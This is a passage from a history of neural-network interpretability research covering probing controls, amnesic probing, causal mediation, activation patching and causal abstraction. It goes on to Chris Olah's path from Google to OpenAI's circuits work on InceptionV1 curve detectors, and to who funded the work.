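| Probe | Real parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the large one could learn nearly any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is only weak evidence about ELMo. On a task about parse trees, a probe of the same size did slightly better on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, helped little. Making the hidden layer much smaller worked better and barely reduced accuracy.

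Measuring selectivity could also change which layer looked better. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for predicting parts of speech, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same result, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher in the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 in the first. The first layer may have scored better only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

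Other researchers disputed the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the random task does not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control was misleading. Its method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

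### Removing what the probe finds

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the model contains the information. In the invented example, the probe reads the plural from the second neuron, but the rest of the model might not use that neuron. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting the information and testing whether the model performed worse at its task.

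They trained a linear probe for a property and then removed the directions it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing h with h − (w·h)w. Then they trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Repetition is necessary because a network can store the same information more than once. In the invented example, all three neurons differ between the two sentences, so a probe could still detect the plural from the other two if only the second were erased.

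Elazar and colleagues did this to the final vectors of the smaller version of BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Deleting anything from a vector may do damage, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In the results below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction, random removal (%) | Word prediction, property removed (%) |
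|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Parts of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. A probe could also find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but BERT predicted words slightly better when that information was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the last. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between how accurately a probe could detect a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties are very few for a correlation, but the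 phrase boundary result alone shows that a model can carry information it does not use at that point.

The result for grammatical dependency is less convincing than it may look in the table, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its training, the two kinds of removal did exactly the same harm. They also gave the deleted property back to the model and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency, so the procedure had also removed other information.

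### Causal mediation

A more precise test changes one component at a time. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted one from statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. The paper treated a language model's neurons and attention heads as mediators between the text and the prediction.

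They used the method to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Given "The nurse said that", a model put the probability of "he" as the next word at 3.1% and that of "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio:

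13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to the value it had when the text contained "man". To measure the direct effect, they replaced "nurse" with "man" in the text but held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Researchers can run the same sentence through a language model with and without a change, whereas in a drug trial they cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

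Much of the bias effect passed through a small share of the components. Some components strengthened one another, while others worked fairly independently. Larger models showed larger effects. The total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised Vig and colleagues because a neural network's parts do not generally combine by addition. These patterns held in all three models that predict the next word, and less strongly in models like BERT that fill in missing words.

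### A worked example of activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect in this way is activation patching. The small model with three neurons can show how it works. All the numbers are again invented. Suppose the model chooses between "are" and "is" with the score

L = 2h₁ + 0h₂ + h₃ − 2

where a positive score favours "are".

1. Run the model on "The dogs near the gate" and save the activations, (2, 3, 1). The score is 4 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 3, so the model predicts "are".
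2. Run it on "The dog near the gate". The activations are (0, 1, 0) and the score is −2, so it predicts "is". The gap between the two scores is 5.
3. Run the singular sentence again, but replace the first neuron's 0 with the saved 2. The score becomes 4 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 2, and the model now predicts "are". This one neuron accounts for 4 of the 5 points.
4. Put the first neuron back and patch the second, replacing 1 with 3. The score stays at −2.
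5. Put the second neuron back and patch the third, replacing 0 with 1. The score rises to −1, which accounts for the last point.

The probe decoded the plural from the second neuron, but patching shows that this neuron has no effect on the choice of verb. The three effects add up to 5 only because the score is a simple sum. In a real model, two components may both be capable of the same job, so that changing either one alone has little effect, or they may matter only in combination. The two sentences here differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so the patch tests for number. If they also differed in tense, it would be unclear which difference caused the effect.

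Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two groups in 2020, Vig and colleagues and a team led by Atticus Geiger. Nanda instead credited the technique to ROME, a 2022 model-editing paper.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Geiger and his colleagues at Stanford tried to test a complete hypothesis about the steps of a computation, using a version of patching they called an interchange intervention.

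Researchers can test the hypothesis that a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, by first computing S = x + y, holding S in a certain group of neurons, and then adding z. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and copy the activations of those neurons into a run on (1, 2, 3), where the answer would normally be 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. If it outputs something else, either the neurons do not hold S or the network does not add in that order. When the outputs match the hypothesis for every pair of inputs, the simple procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning an accurate simplification of how it works. The underlying theory came from philosophers and computer scientists who study causation.

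Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interchange interventions on a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. "Dog" implies "animal", but "not an animal" implies "not a dog", so a system has to compare the two words and then reverse the result if there is a negation. On some subsets of the examples, swapping the activations that seemed to hold the comparison changed BERT's answers as this procedure predicts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, connected the method to the formal theory of causal abstraction and tried it on harder sentences, where they again found a match for only part of the procedure.

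Like the circuits research then under way at OpenAI, this work tried to recover the steps of a computation from a network's internals. Geiger's group started with a hypothesized procedure and looked for it in the network, so they could miss a method that nobody had thought of. But they could also derive exact predictions from the hypothesis, which could fail when tested.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

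Linear probes are still widely used. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, lists earlier uses that include studying when language models make things up and reducing sycophancy, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers also still use Hewitt and Liang's control. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control task the same way, by assigning each word a random part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review for readers interested in AI safety, recommends selectivity as a check on probes. It reasonably treats high selectivity as a sign that the model really encodes a property, but high selectivity does not show whether the model uses that property.

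Some researchers now combine probes with patching. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

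### A workshop and a conference track

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the researchers who studied language models' internals had trouble finding an audience at first. That changed after the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018. The workshop immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In July 2020, the association's main conference had its first track for interpretability and analysis, four months after Olah's group introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

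Several of the same researchers were active throughout this period. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the workshop's founders, co-wrote Adi and colleagues' paper on sentence vectors and Vig and colleagues' paper on gender bias. Hewitt worked on the structural probe and the control tasks. When Olah and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, the field already had its own methods, meetings and arguments about evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the circuits approach new in computer vision but a direct continuation of existing work in language research. This view later contributed to complaints about rediscovery.

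### Funding and reasons

The funding resembles that of the vision research. The table includes *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), which came out of a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University.

| Work | Public money | Companies and other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues, 2016 | None named | IBM (employer of some authors) |
| Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Canadian and Quebec research councils; Canada Research Chairs; public computing centres | CIFAR, a Canadian research institute |
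| Hewitt and Manning, 2019 | None named | Gift from Tencent |
| Hewitt and Liang, 2019 | US government award for early-career scientists | None named |
| *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines*, 2019 | None named | Johns Hopkins University; gifts from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mitsubishi Electric |

Vig worked on the gender bias research at the Palo Alto Research Center, with co-authors at Harvard and the Technion in Israel. Elazar and colleagues worked at Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. No effective altruist funder appears in the table. The researchers may have had other grants, but it is hard to argue that probing needed the movement's money to get started.

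None of these papers gives catastrophic AI risk as a motivation. Adi and colleagues wanted a better way to compare sentence vectors than testing them on large tasks. Alain and Bengio hoped to diagnose badly designed networks, and Hewitt and Manning thought their question mattered to linguists and to people building better models. Elazar and colleagues offered a debugging tool. Vig and colleagues were the most concerned with harm and wanted to know how a model comes to associate nurses with women. Their work would count as AI safety research on the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, but their concern came from research on fairness and social bias.

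## Chris Olah before OpenAI, 2012–2018

Chris Olah started working on neural networks in late 2012 or early 2013 and spent most of the next five years at Google, where he developed ways to visualize what individual neurons respond to. He had friends in the effective altruism movement, advised its largest grantmaker and co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety. Whether any of this led him to interpretability depends largely on the order of events, which he described in two interviews in 2021.

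### From 3D printers to Google Brain

Olah gave both interviews to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that the Centre for Effective Altruism was partly set up to support. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says he left university to help an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. Between court hearings he designed 3D printers and worked on free software for designing objects to print. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. Peter Thiel, the investor behind the fellowship, had also given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but he was not paying Olah to study AI, since Olah began the fellowship working on 3D printers.

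About a year later Olah switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, a scientist he knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar to practise the material, just after a neural network had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Olah's main collaborator on 3D printing had also dropped out. Olah says that a dinner in 2012 or 2013 with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky "contributed a little bit" too. Amodei, a friend of Olah's and then a graduate student, had met Karnofsky by donating part of his stipend to GiveWell, where Karnofsky worked before heading Open Philanthropy. At the dinner, Olah argued that free design software could bring 3D printers to everyone and perhaps end scarcity. Karnofsky replied that the project didn't seem valuable but would be a good way to develop skills.

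The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Karnofsky had suggested machine learning instead. Olah answered, "No, not at all," and said he had been "completely separately excited" about it. He was 19 and couldn't stop thinking about the fact that neural networks did things nobody knew how to program, and that nobody knew what was going on inside them.

Olah was still promoting 3D printers at the dinner, so he must have met Karnofsky before he had fully changed fields, and the meeting helped put him off 3D printing. This was a real and early tie to effective altruism, but Karnofsky did not point him towards neural networks, and only later came to see AI risk as a priority himself. Olah's account should be treated with caution because he was recalling events from eight years earlier, but he was talking to an effective altruist organisation and had little to gain by playing down its influence.

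An earlier record, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), supports his dates. It contains notes from two discussions with Karnofsky that March and April. Olah had by then been working on machine learning for two to two and a half years, so he must have started between autumn 2012 and spring 2013. The dinner could have come shortly before or after he first became interested.

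Nielsen treated Olah much like one of his graduate students for six months to a year. Olah then wrote to research groups asking to visit. When Yoshua Bengio advertised for PhD students, Olah spent about a week writing his email and won a place, but turned it down. Bengio had co-written the 2009 paper on activation maximisation, the search for an image that excites a chosen neuron, so Olah might well have reached the same subject through a university. Instead, he gave a talk at Google, where the engineer Jeff Dean offered him an internship at Google Brain, a research group of about 30 people. The internship lasted two years, and Google later hired him full time.

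At Google he mostly talked to colleagues about research. He tried to have a few conversations about effective altruism and thinks that people "were just confused by me". His colleagues, who taught him, paid him and collaborated with him, did not share his evident interest in the movement.

### Topology and dimensionality reduction

Olah first tried to understand neural networks mostly by studying whole networks and layers rather than single neurons. In one early project, he looked at how a network's performance depended on settings such as its number of layers. In another, he treated each layer as a way of bending space so that different kinds of inputs ended up in different places. He wrote about this on his blog in 2014, using networks with so few neurons per layer that he could draw what every layer did.

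Suppose a network has to separate a disc of blue points from a ring of red points around it. The blue points lie within 1/3 of the centre, and the red ones lie between 2/3 and 1. With two neurons in each layer, the network can stretch, rotate and bend the plane. As long as it neither tears the plane nor presses different points together, the ring will still surround the disc, and no straight line can separate the two colours. A third dimension solves the problem. If the network gives each point a height of

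z = x² + y²

then no blue point is higher than 1/9 and no red point is lower than 4/9, so a flat sheet at height 1/4 separates them. Topology, the study of shapes under this kind of bending, therefore shows why some tasks need wider layers, however many layers the network has.

Practical image networks have hundreds of neurons in a layer, and nobody can draw a space with hundreds of dimensions. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says the topological approach doesn't scale "to anything beyond the most trivial systems".

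He also tried dimensionality reduction, which turns a layer's activations into a flat map. Each input becomes a dot, and inputs that the network represents similarly should land close together. Some distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points can all be the same distance apart on a flat map, while 101 can be in the activation space of a layer with 100 neurons. Even an accurate map would show only which inputs the network treats as alike, not how it came to do so. Olah says the method didn't work very well either, at least for him.

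He settled on an "almost stupidly simple" approach of finding out what each neuron does, then how the neurons connect. Researchers could already interpret the weights in a network's first layer, but to interpret a deeper weight they first had to know what the two neurons it connects responded to.

### DeepDream

Alex Mordvintsev, another Google researcher, made the first DeepDream images. Olah heard him give a talk about them and dropped all his other projects to join in. In 2015 they published the results with their colleague Mike Tyka, and the pictures of dogs and towers growing out of clouds became famous.

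Like activation maximisation, DeepDream changes the image and leaves the network alone. But instead of aiming at one chosen neuron, it can take a whole layer and amplify whatever the layer has already begun to detect. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the activations in the layer, the program increases

L = ½(h₁² + h₂² + …)

by moving the image in the direction of the gradient

∇L = h₁∇h₁ + h₂∇h₂ + …

Each neuron's influence on the image is multiplied by its current activation. If a cloud activates a dog neuron at 3 and a tower neuron at 1, the dog neuron's gradient counts three times as much. The next image looks slightly more like a dog, which activates the dog neuron further, and so on until a dog appears in the cloud.

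Olah also used the method to produce pictures of whole categories. The network's picture of a barbell included arms, which suggested that it had learned to use arms as a clue. This was useful to know about the network, but others had already made this kind of discovery. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues had made pictures of whole categories, and Zeiler and Fergus had found a filter that responded to the grass behind objects. Olah remembers very few people thinking about the insides of networks at the time and names Zeiler and Mordvintsev. That may be true of the people around him, but it leaves out several academic groups.

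The attention lasted a month or two and brought emails from psychologists who wanted to compare the images with hallucinations, but it did little for the research. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues hadn't really understood what they had discovered. He compared DeepDream to the distorted glass that somebody must have noticed before anyone built a microscope. He says he joined the project because he was excited by a mystery, and he doesn't mention safety in that part of the story.

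### Feature visualisation

The better lens came in 2017, when Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published *Feature Visualization*. It dealt with a familiar problem with activation maximisation: an unrestricted search often finds a speckled pattern that excites the neuron strongly but tells a person nothing. The remedy is to restrict the search, which mathematicians call regularisation. One way is to subtract a penalty R(x) for rough images:

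x* = arg max [h(x) − λR(x)]

where h(x) is the neuron's activation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another way is to move the image about slightly at each step and look for one that excites the neuron wherever it lands:

x* = arg max E[h(T(x))]

where T is a random small shift, rotation or change of size, and E is the average over these changes.

An invented example with four pixels shows how both methods work. Roughness here is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ is 2.

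| | Speckled image (1, 0, 1, 0) | Smoother image (1, 1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10 | 8 |
| Roughness | 3 | 1 |
| Activation minus 2 × roughness | 4 | 6 |
| Activation after a shift of one pixel | 0 | 6 |
| Average over the two positions | 5 | 7 |

The speckled image scores higher if only the activation counts, but the smoother one scores higher under either restriction. Both restrictions have drawbacks. A roughness penalty, for example, also discourages real edges, such as the one in the middle of the smoother image. A third method uses a second network, trained on photographs, to restrict the search to images that resemble them. This produces the most natural pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

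Earlier work, including *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* in 2015, had already used several of these restrictions. Olah and his colleagues compared the different kinds, combined them and produced clear pictures for neurons throughout a large image network. They also searched for several different images that excited the same neuron, since one image may show only part of what a neuron detects. They found that one neuron responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, an early example of the neurons with several meanings that later complicated circuits research.

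Olah prefers these optimised images to a collection of the photographs that most activate a neuron because they separate correlation from causation. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be responding to fur, grass or a lead. In an optimised image, everything is there because it raised the neuron's activation. However, the image doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that neuron. It also shows an extreme case of what the neuron responds to. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the strange colours appear partly because some neurons respond to any difference in colour across a line, regardless of which two colours are involved.

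### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Olah published with six colleagues in 2018, combined these pictures with attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps. Olah and his colleagues scored neurons inside the network instead of pixels and showed each neuron's feature visualisation, so a reader could see that the network had relied on, say, a detector for floppy ears.

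They used a simple linear estimate. If aᵢ is a neuron's activation and S is the difference between the scores for two categories, the neuron's contribution is roughly

aᵢ × ∂S/∂aᵢ

In an invented example, the categories are "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". A floppy-ear detector with activation 3 and gradient 0.5 contributes 1.5, which favours the dog. A pointed-ear detector with activation 1 and gradient −0.4 contributes −0.4, which favours the cat. A saliency map might highlight the ears in both cases without showing what the network had detected there.

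A layer has too many neurons to display all at once, so they also sorted the activations into a few groups that tended to occur together. Network Dissection, the MIT method from 2017, had already described neurons one at a time, but it relied on a list of concepts that people had labelled in advance. Feature visualisation needs no such list, so it can reveal something nobody thought to include. However, a person has to interpret the picture, whereas Network Dissection gives a score that anyone can check.

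A linear estimate can be wrong for the same reasons as a saliency map. The paper also did not explain how the weights built a floppy-ear detector out of simpler features, which the later circuits work aimed to explain. Amodei nevertheless dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability to 2014–2020 in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and says that Olah began working on it at Google. The ideas behind this work came mostly from computer vision and from other people at Google, which also paid his salary.

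### Distill and who paid for its prize

Both papers appeared in Distill, an online journal Olah had helped found. 80,000 Hours dates the founding to 2018, but the journal was already attracting money for a prize in March 2017. Its articles often included interactive diagrams. Olah believed that people who wrote excellent explanations got little academic credit because they published them as blog posts. If the same work appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, universities might count it towards a job or promotion.

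He had complained about this before Distill existed. According to Open Philanthropy's notes from 2015, he thought that researchers had too little incentive to explain things well, and that deep learning papers often left out details other people needed to repeat the work. He had the same complaint about mathematics teaching, including calculus. Nothing in these remarks suggests that the idea came from Karnofsky. If anything, Olah was describing the problem to a funder that later paid to address it.

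AI companies and their staff supplied much of the journal's backing. In an announcement titled *Distill*, OpenAI said it supported the journal's launch and that its researcher Andrej Karpathy would join the steering committee. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped fund the Distill Prize for clear explanations of machine learning, which was open to work published anywhere.

Open Philanthropy recommended contributing $25,000, or 20%, of the prize's initial $125,000 endowment, according to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017). The rest came from Olah, Brockman, Jeff Dean and the AI company DeepMind. Open Philanthropy also agreed to run the prize, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

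The funder's main reasons for supporting the prize were to encourage a culture of understanding machine learning thoroughly and to meet researchers who thought clearly, some of whom might also become interested in AI risk. It mentioned that clearer explanations could make machine learning more interpretable, but added that this "was not a major consideration". It thought the prize would probably go ahead without its money, estimating a 60% chance that it would run just as well, a 30% chance that it would run less well and a 10% chance that it would not happen. These are the funder's guesses, and Distill's staff reviewed the page before publication, but a funder trying to exaggerate its role would be unlikely to have chosen those numbers.

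The prize money rewarded authors and did not pay for the research on feature visualisation. But Olah and Open Philanthropy were on good terms by 2017, when he was one of its technical advisers and it gave a grant to a prize he had helped endow.

Distill disappointed Olah in some ways. By 2021 he thought the main obstacle to interactive articles had been the effort they took, rather than a lack of credit. A good one might take five times as much work as an ordinary paper, and the people who wrote them did so because they badly wanted to. Flexible institutions would reward such work wherever it appeared, while traditional ones thought Distill too strange to count. Some outsiders also thought it corrupt that a small group of friends ran the journal and published in it. Olah still valued it as an example of what explanations could be like. Distill mattered to the history of interpretability because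 it gave him and his collaborators somewhere to publish long, heavily illustrated studies of single networks.

### AI safety and the writing on transparency

In June 2016 Olah published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper is about accidents that might happen when a machine learning system does something its designers did not intend. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post with the same title, called four of the six "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy, and MIRI (2016) names them as Olah, Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt. In the notes from spring 2015, Amodei and Steinhardt already had the title of scientific adviser but Olah did not, so he probably became an adviser between then and Karnofsky's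 post.

This is much stronger evidence of involvement than a dinner in 2012 or 2013, but it concerns a different line of research. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did not include interpretability among its five problems, and mentioned transparency only in a list of related questions, alongside privacy and fairness. If Olah had taken up interpretability mainly to prevent AI accidents, he might have been expected to give it more prominence, although he was one of six authors and did not choose the problems alone.

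*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) introduced the paper to Google's readers. In it, Olah called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to base it on real machine learning research. So he cared about the subject but did not simply adopt the approach of the organisations that had written about it before him.

Some of those organisations had also discussed transparency. In August 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published "Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems". He argued that engineers have more ways to check a system if they can inspect how it works, and that many of the most useful AI methods are among the hardest to inspect. He gave a reason to want interpretable systems but no method for studying the neurons in an existing network. Olah had begun working on machine learning by spring 2013.

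The Future of Life Institute gave grants for research on safe and beneficial AI in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy's staff looked through the first round of applications with Amodei's help, concluded that the $6 million available would not cover all the promising ones, and decided to add money. Open Philanthropy says Amodei also joined the review panel. The notes of that spring's conversations with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt mention "transparent/robust AI" as an area where some of the institute's grantees were working, and recommend that the field pay more attention to transparency.

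The notes attribute those remarks to the group, not to Olah, but they show that by 2015 he was taking part in discussions where people treated transparency as a safety problem. He had already been visualising networks for some time, on his blog and at Google, where one of his projects was to understand a translation system. The institute's grants came too late to have started him on the subject.

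In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky listed transparency and understandability among the technical challenges where progress might help reduce accidents. He also noted that most organisations working on AI risk had connections to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience of mainstream machine learning. Olah and Amodei were unusual in belonging to both communities. By 2016, though, MIRI had not talked much with either of them about the reasoning behind its research agenda.

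There is therefore no documented case of MIRI or the Future of Life Institute influencing Olah's choice of subject. When he explained the choice in 2021, he mentioned Nielsen's seminar, his collaborator's departure, the dinner and his own curiosity, but not this writing. They could still have influenced him, since he could have picked up the same ideas from Amodei or from reading online.

In 2021, Olah told 80,000 Hours that he cared about his research for safety reasons and also because he just wanted to understand how neural networks worked. He also compared choosing a research topic to investing, and said that a researcher can do better than the market by caring about something other people neglect, such as safety or animal welfare, or by having an insight they lack. He put much of his own work in the second group, because he believed that people could understand neural networks with enough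 effort, and most researchers were not betting on it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post written after he moved to OpenAI, describes him as thinking a lot about how interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Safety may well have become a larger part of his motivation over time, but the interviews do not show when.

Towards the end of his time at Google, Olah wanted to build a group around his own approach to interpretability and share its results while the work was still in progress. He discussed this with his manager and Dean, who were both supportive, and all three agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for it. He went to OpenAI and started a team there.

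## OpenAI's circuits work, 2018–2021

Olah left Google to build a group at OpenAI that became the Clarity team. He first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, around the time he moved. In March 2020 the group began publishing its results in Distill as a series of short articles called the Circuits thread. His colleagues on the project were Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter. According to 80,000 Hours, Olah led OpenAI's interpretability research until December 2020.

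The thread was mostly about InceptionV1, a Google image classifier with about 10,000 neurons. Distill described the plan as trying to understand each neuron and its connections, one neuron at a time. Anyone could follow the work in a chat group, which had more than 600 members by January 2021.

### Three claims about neural networks

The first article, *Zoom In* by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), made three claims:

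1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and each feature corresponds to a direction.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, including networks with different tasks. Olah and his colleagues called this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its claims as speculative and compares them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong.

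A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. In a layer with two neurons whose activations are a₁ and a₂, a feature might be a₁ alone or 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. The group mostly studied single neurons because, after thousands of hours of looking at them, they believed that most were understandable. Many other researchers doubted this. Some studies had found that image networks rely mainly on texture, and others suggested that interpretable neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones.

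Curves were a good test case for this disagreement. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, and a curve is only slightly more complicated than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw, so the researchers could make as many test images as they liked.

### Testing the curve detectors

Ten neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran several tests on these neurons, but did the most laborious ones on only one neuron, number 379.

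The researchers began with feature visualisation, which always produced curves, even when they set the search to find varied images. This shows that curves make the neurons fire strongly, but a neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

To check the weaker responses, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. He labelled each as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing the wrong way or something unrelated. The patches with the strongest activations were reliably curves. But the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata found no curve in many of the patches that activated it weakly.

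How much this matters depends on how much the weak responses should count. To roughly estimate how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's output, the researchers multiplied the level by how often it occurs. If a neuron fires 90 times at strength 1 and 10 times at strength 30, the strong responses are 10% of the total but contribute 300 of the 390 units of activation, or 77%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of neuron 379's output.

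That leaves a lot of activation without an obvious curve, which the researchers attributed to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised which inputs from the previous layer had excited the neuron, many of the "unrelated" patches turned out to contain faint curves. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he was seeing afterimages and no longer trusted himself to spot subtle ones. The explanation is plausible, but would be stronger if someone outside the group had repeated the labelling.

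Another test used a tuning curve, a graph of a neuron's response as one property of the image changes. The researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron. As that neuron's response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to respond.

They then drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. To test whether the neurons responded to any line at the right orientation, they drew angles and gradually rounded them. The neurons responded more strongly as the angles became more like curves. The same drawings exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

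The group had expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them. At that rate, nobody could study every neuron in a network of 10,000. However, *Curve Detectors* says that a visualisation and some example images are usually enough to show a neuron's main function, and that the long investigation mostly confirmed what the researchers had seen at first glance.

Later work has supported the finding about curves but complicated the claim that each feature is one direction. The ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations, and Gorton found more curve features that help fill them (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024). *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats all the curve neurons as fragments of one continuous feature. A network could store an orientation θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and each neuron would then cover only part of the circle.

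The continuous feature would also explain why some families of curve neurons respond equally to two curves half a turn apart. *Structuring Sparsity* found that these neurons use a second component, which varies with 2θ. Since

cos 2(θ + 180°) = cos 2θ

a neuron that uses this component can't tell the two curves apart. On this view the original researchers identified the right property of the image but divided it into too many pieces.

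### How curves are built from smaller curves

A visualisation suggests what a neuron responds to, but only the weights show how the network computes the response. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared the visualisations to variable names in a computer program and the weights to the program's code.

The curve neurons in layer 3b get their main inputs from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each pair of neurons, with one weight for each relative position. If the two neurons respond to curves at similar orientations, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at successive points.

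A simplified example with invented weights has only three points along the curve. Let s be the number of points where a small curve faces the right way, and o the number where one faces the opposite way. The later neuron computes

ReLU(2s − 2o − 3)

For a complete curve, s = 3 and o = 0, so the activation is 3. For a single fragment, the neuron does not fire, because 2 − 3 is negative. It also does not fire if two pieces face the right way and the third faces the wrong way, because 4 − 2 − 3 is negative.

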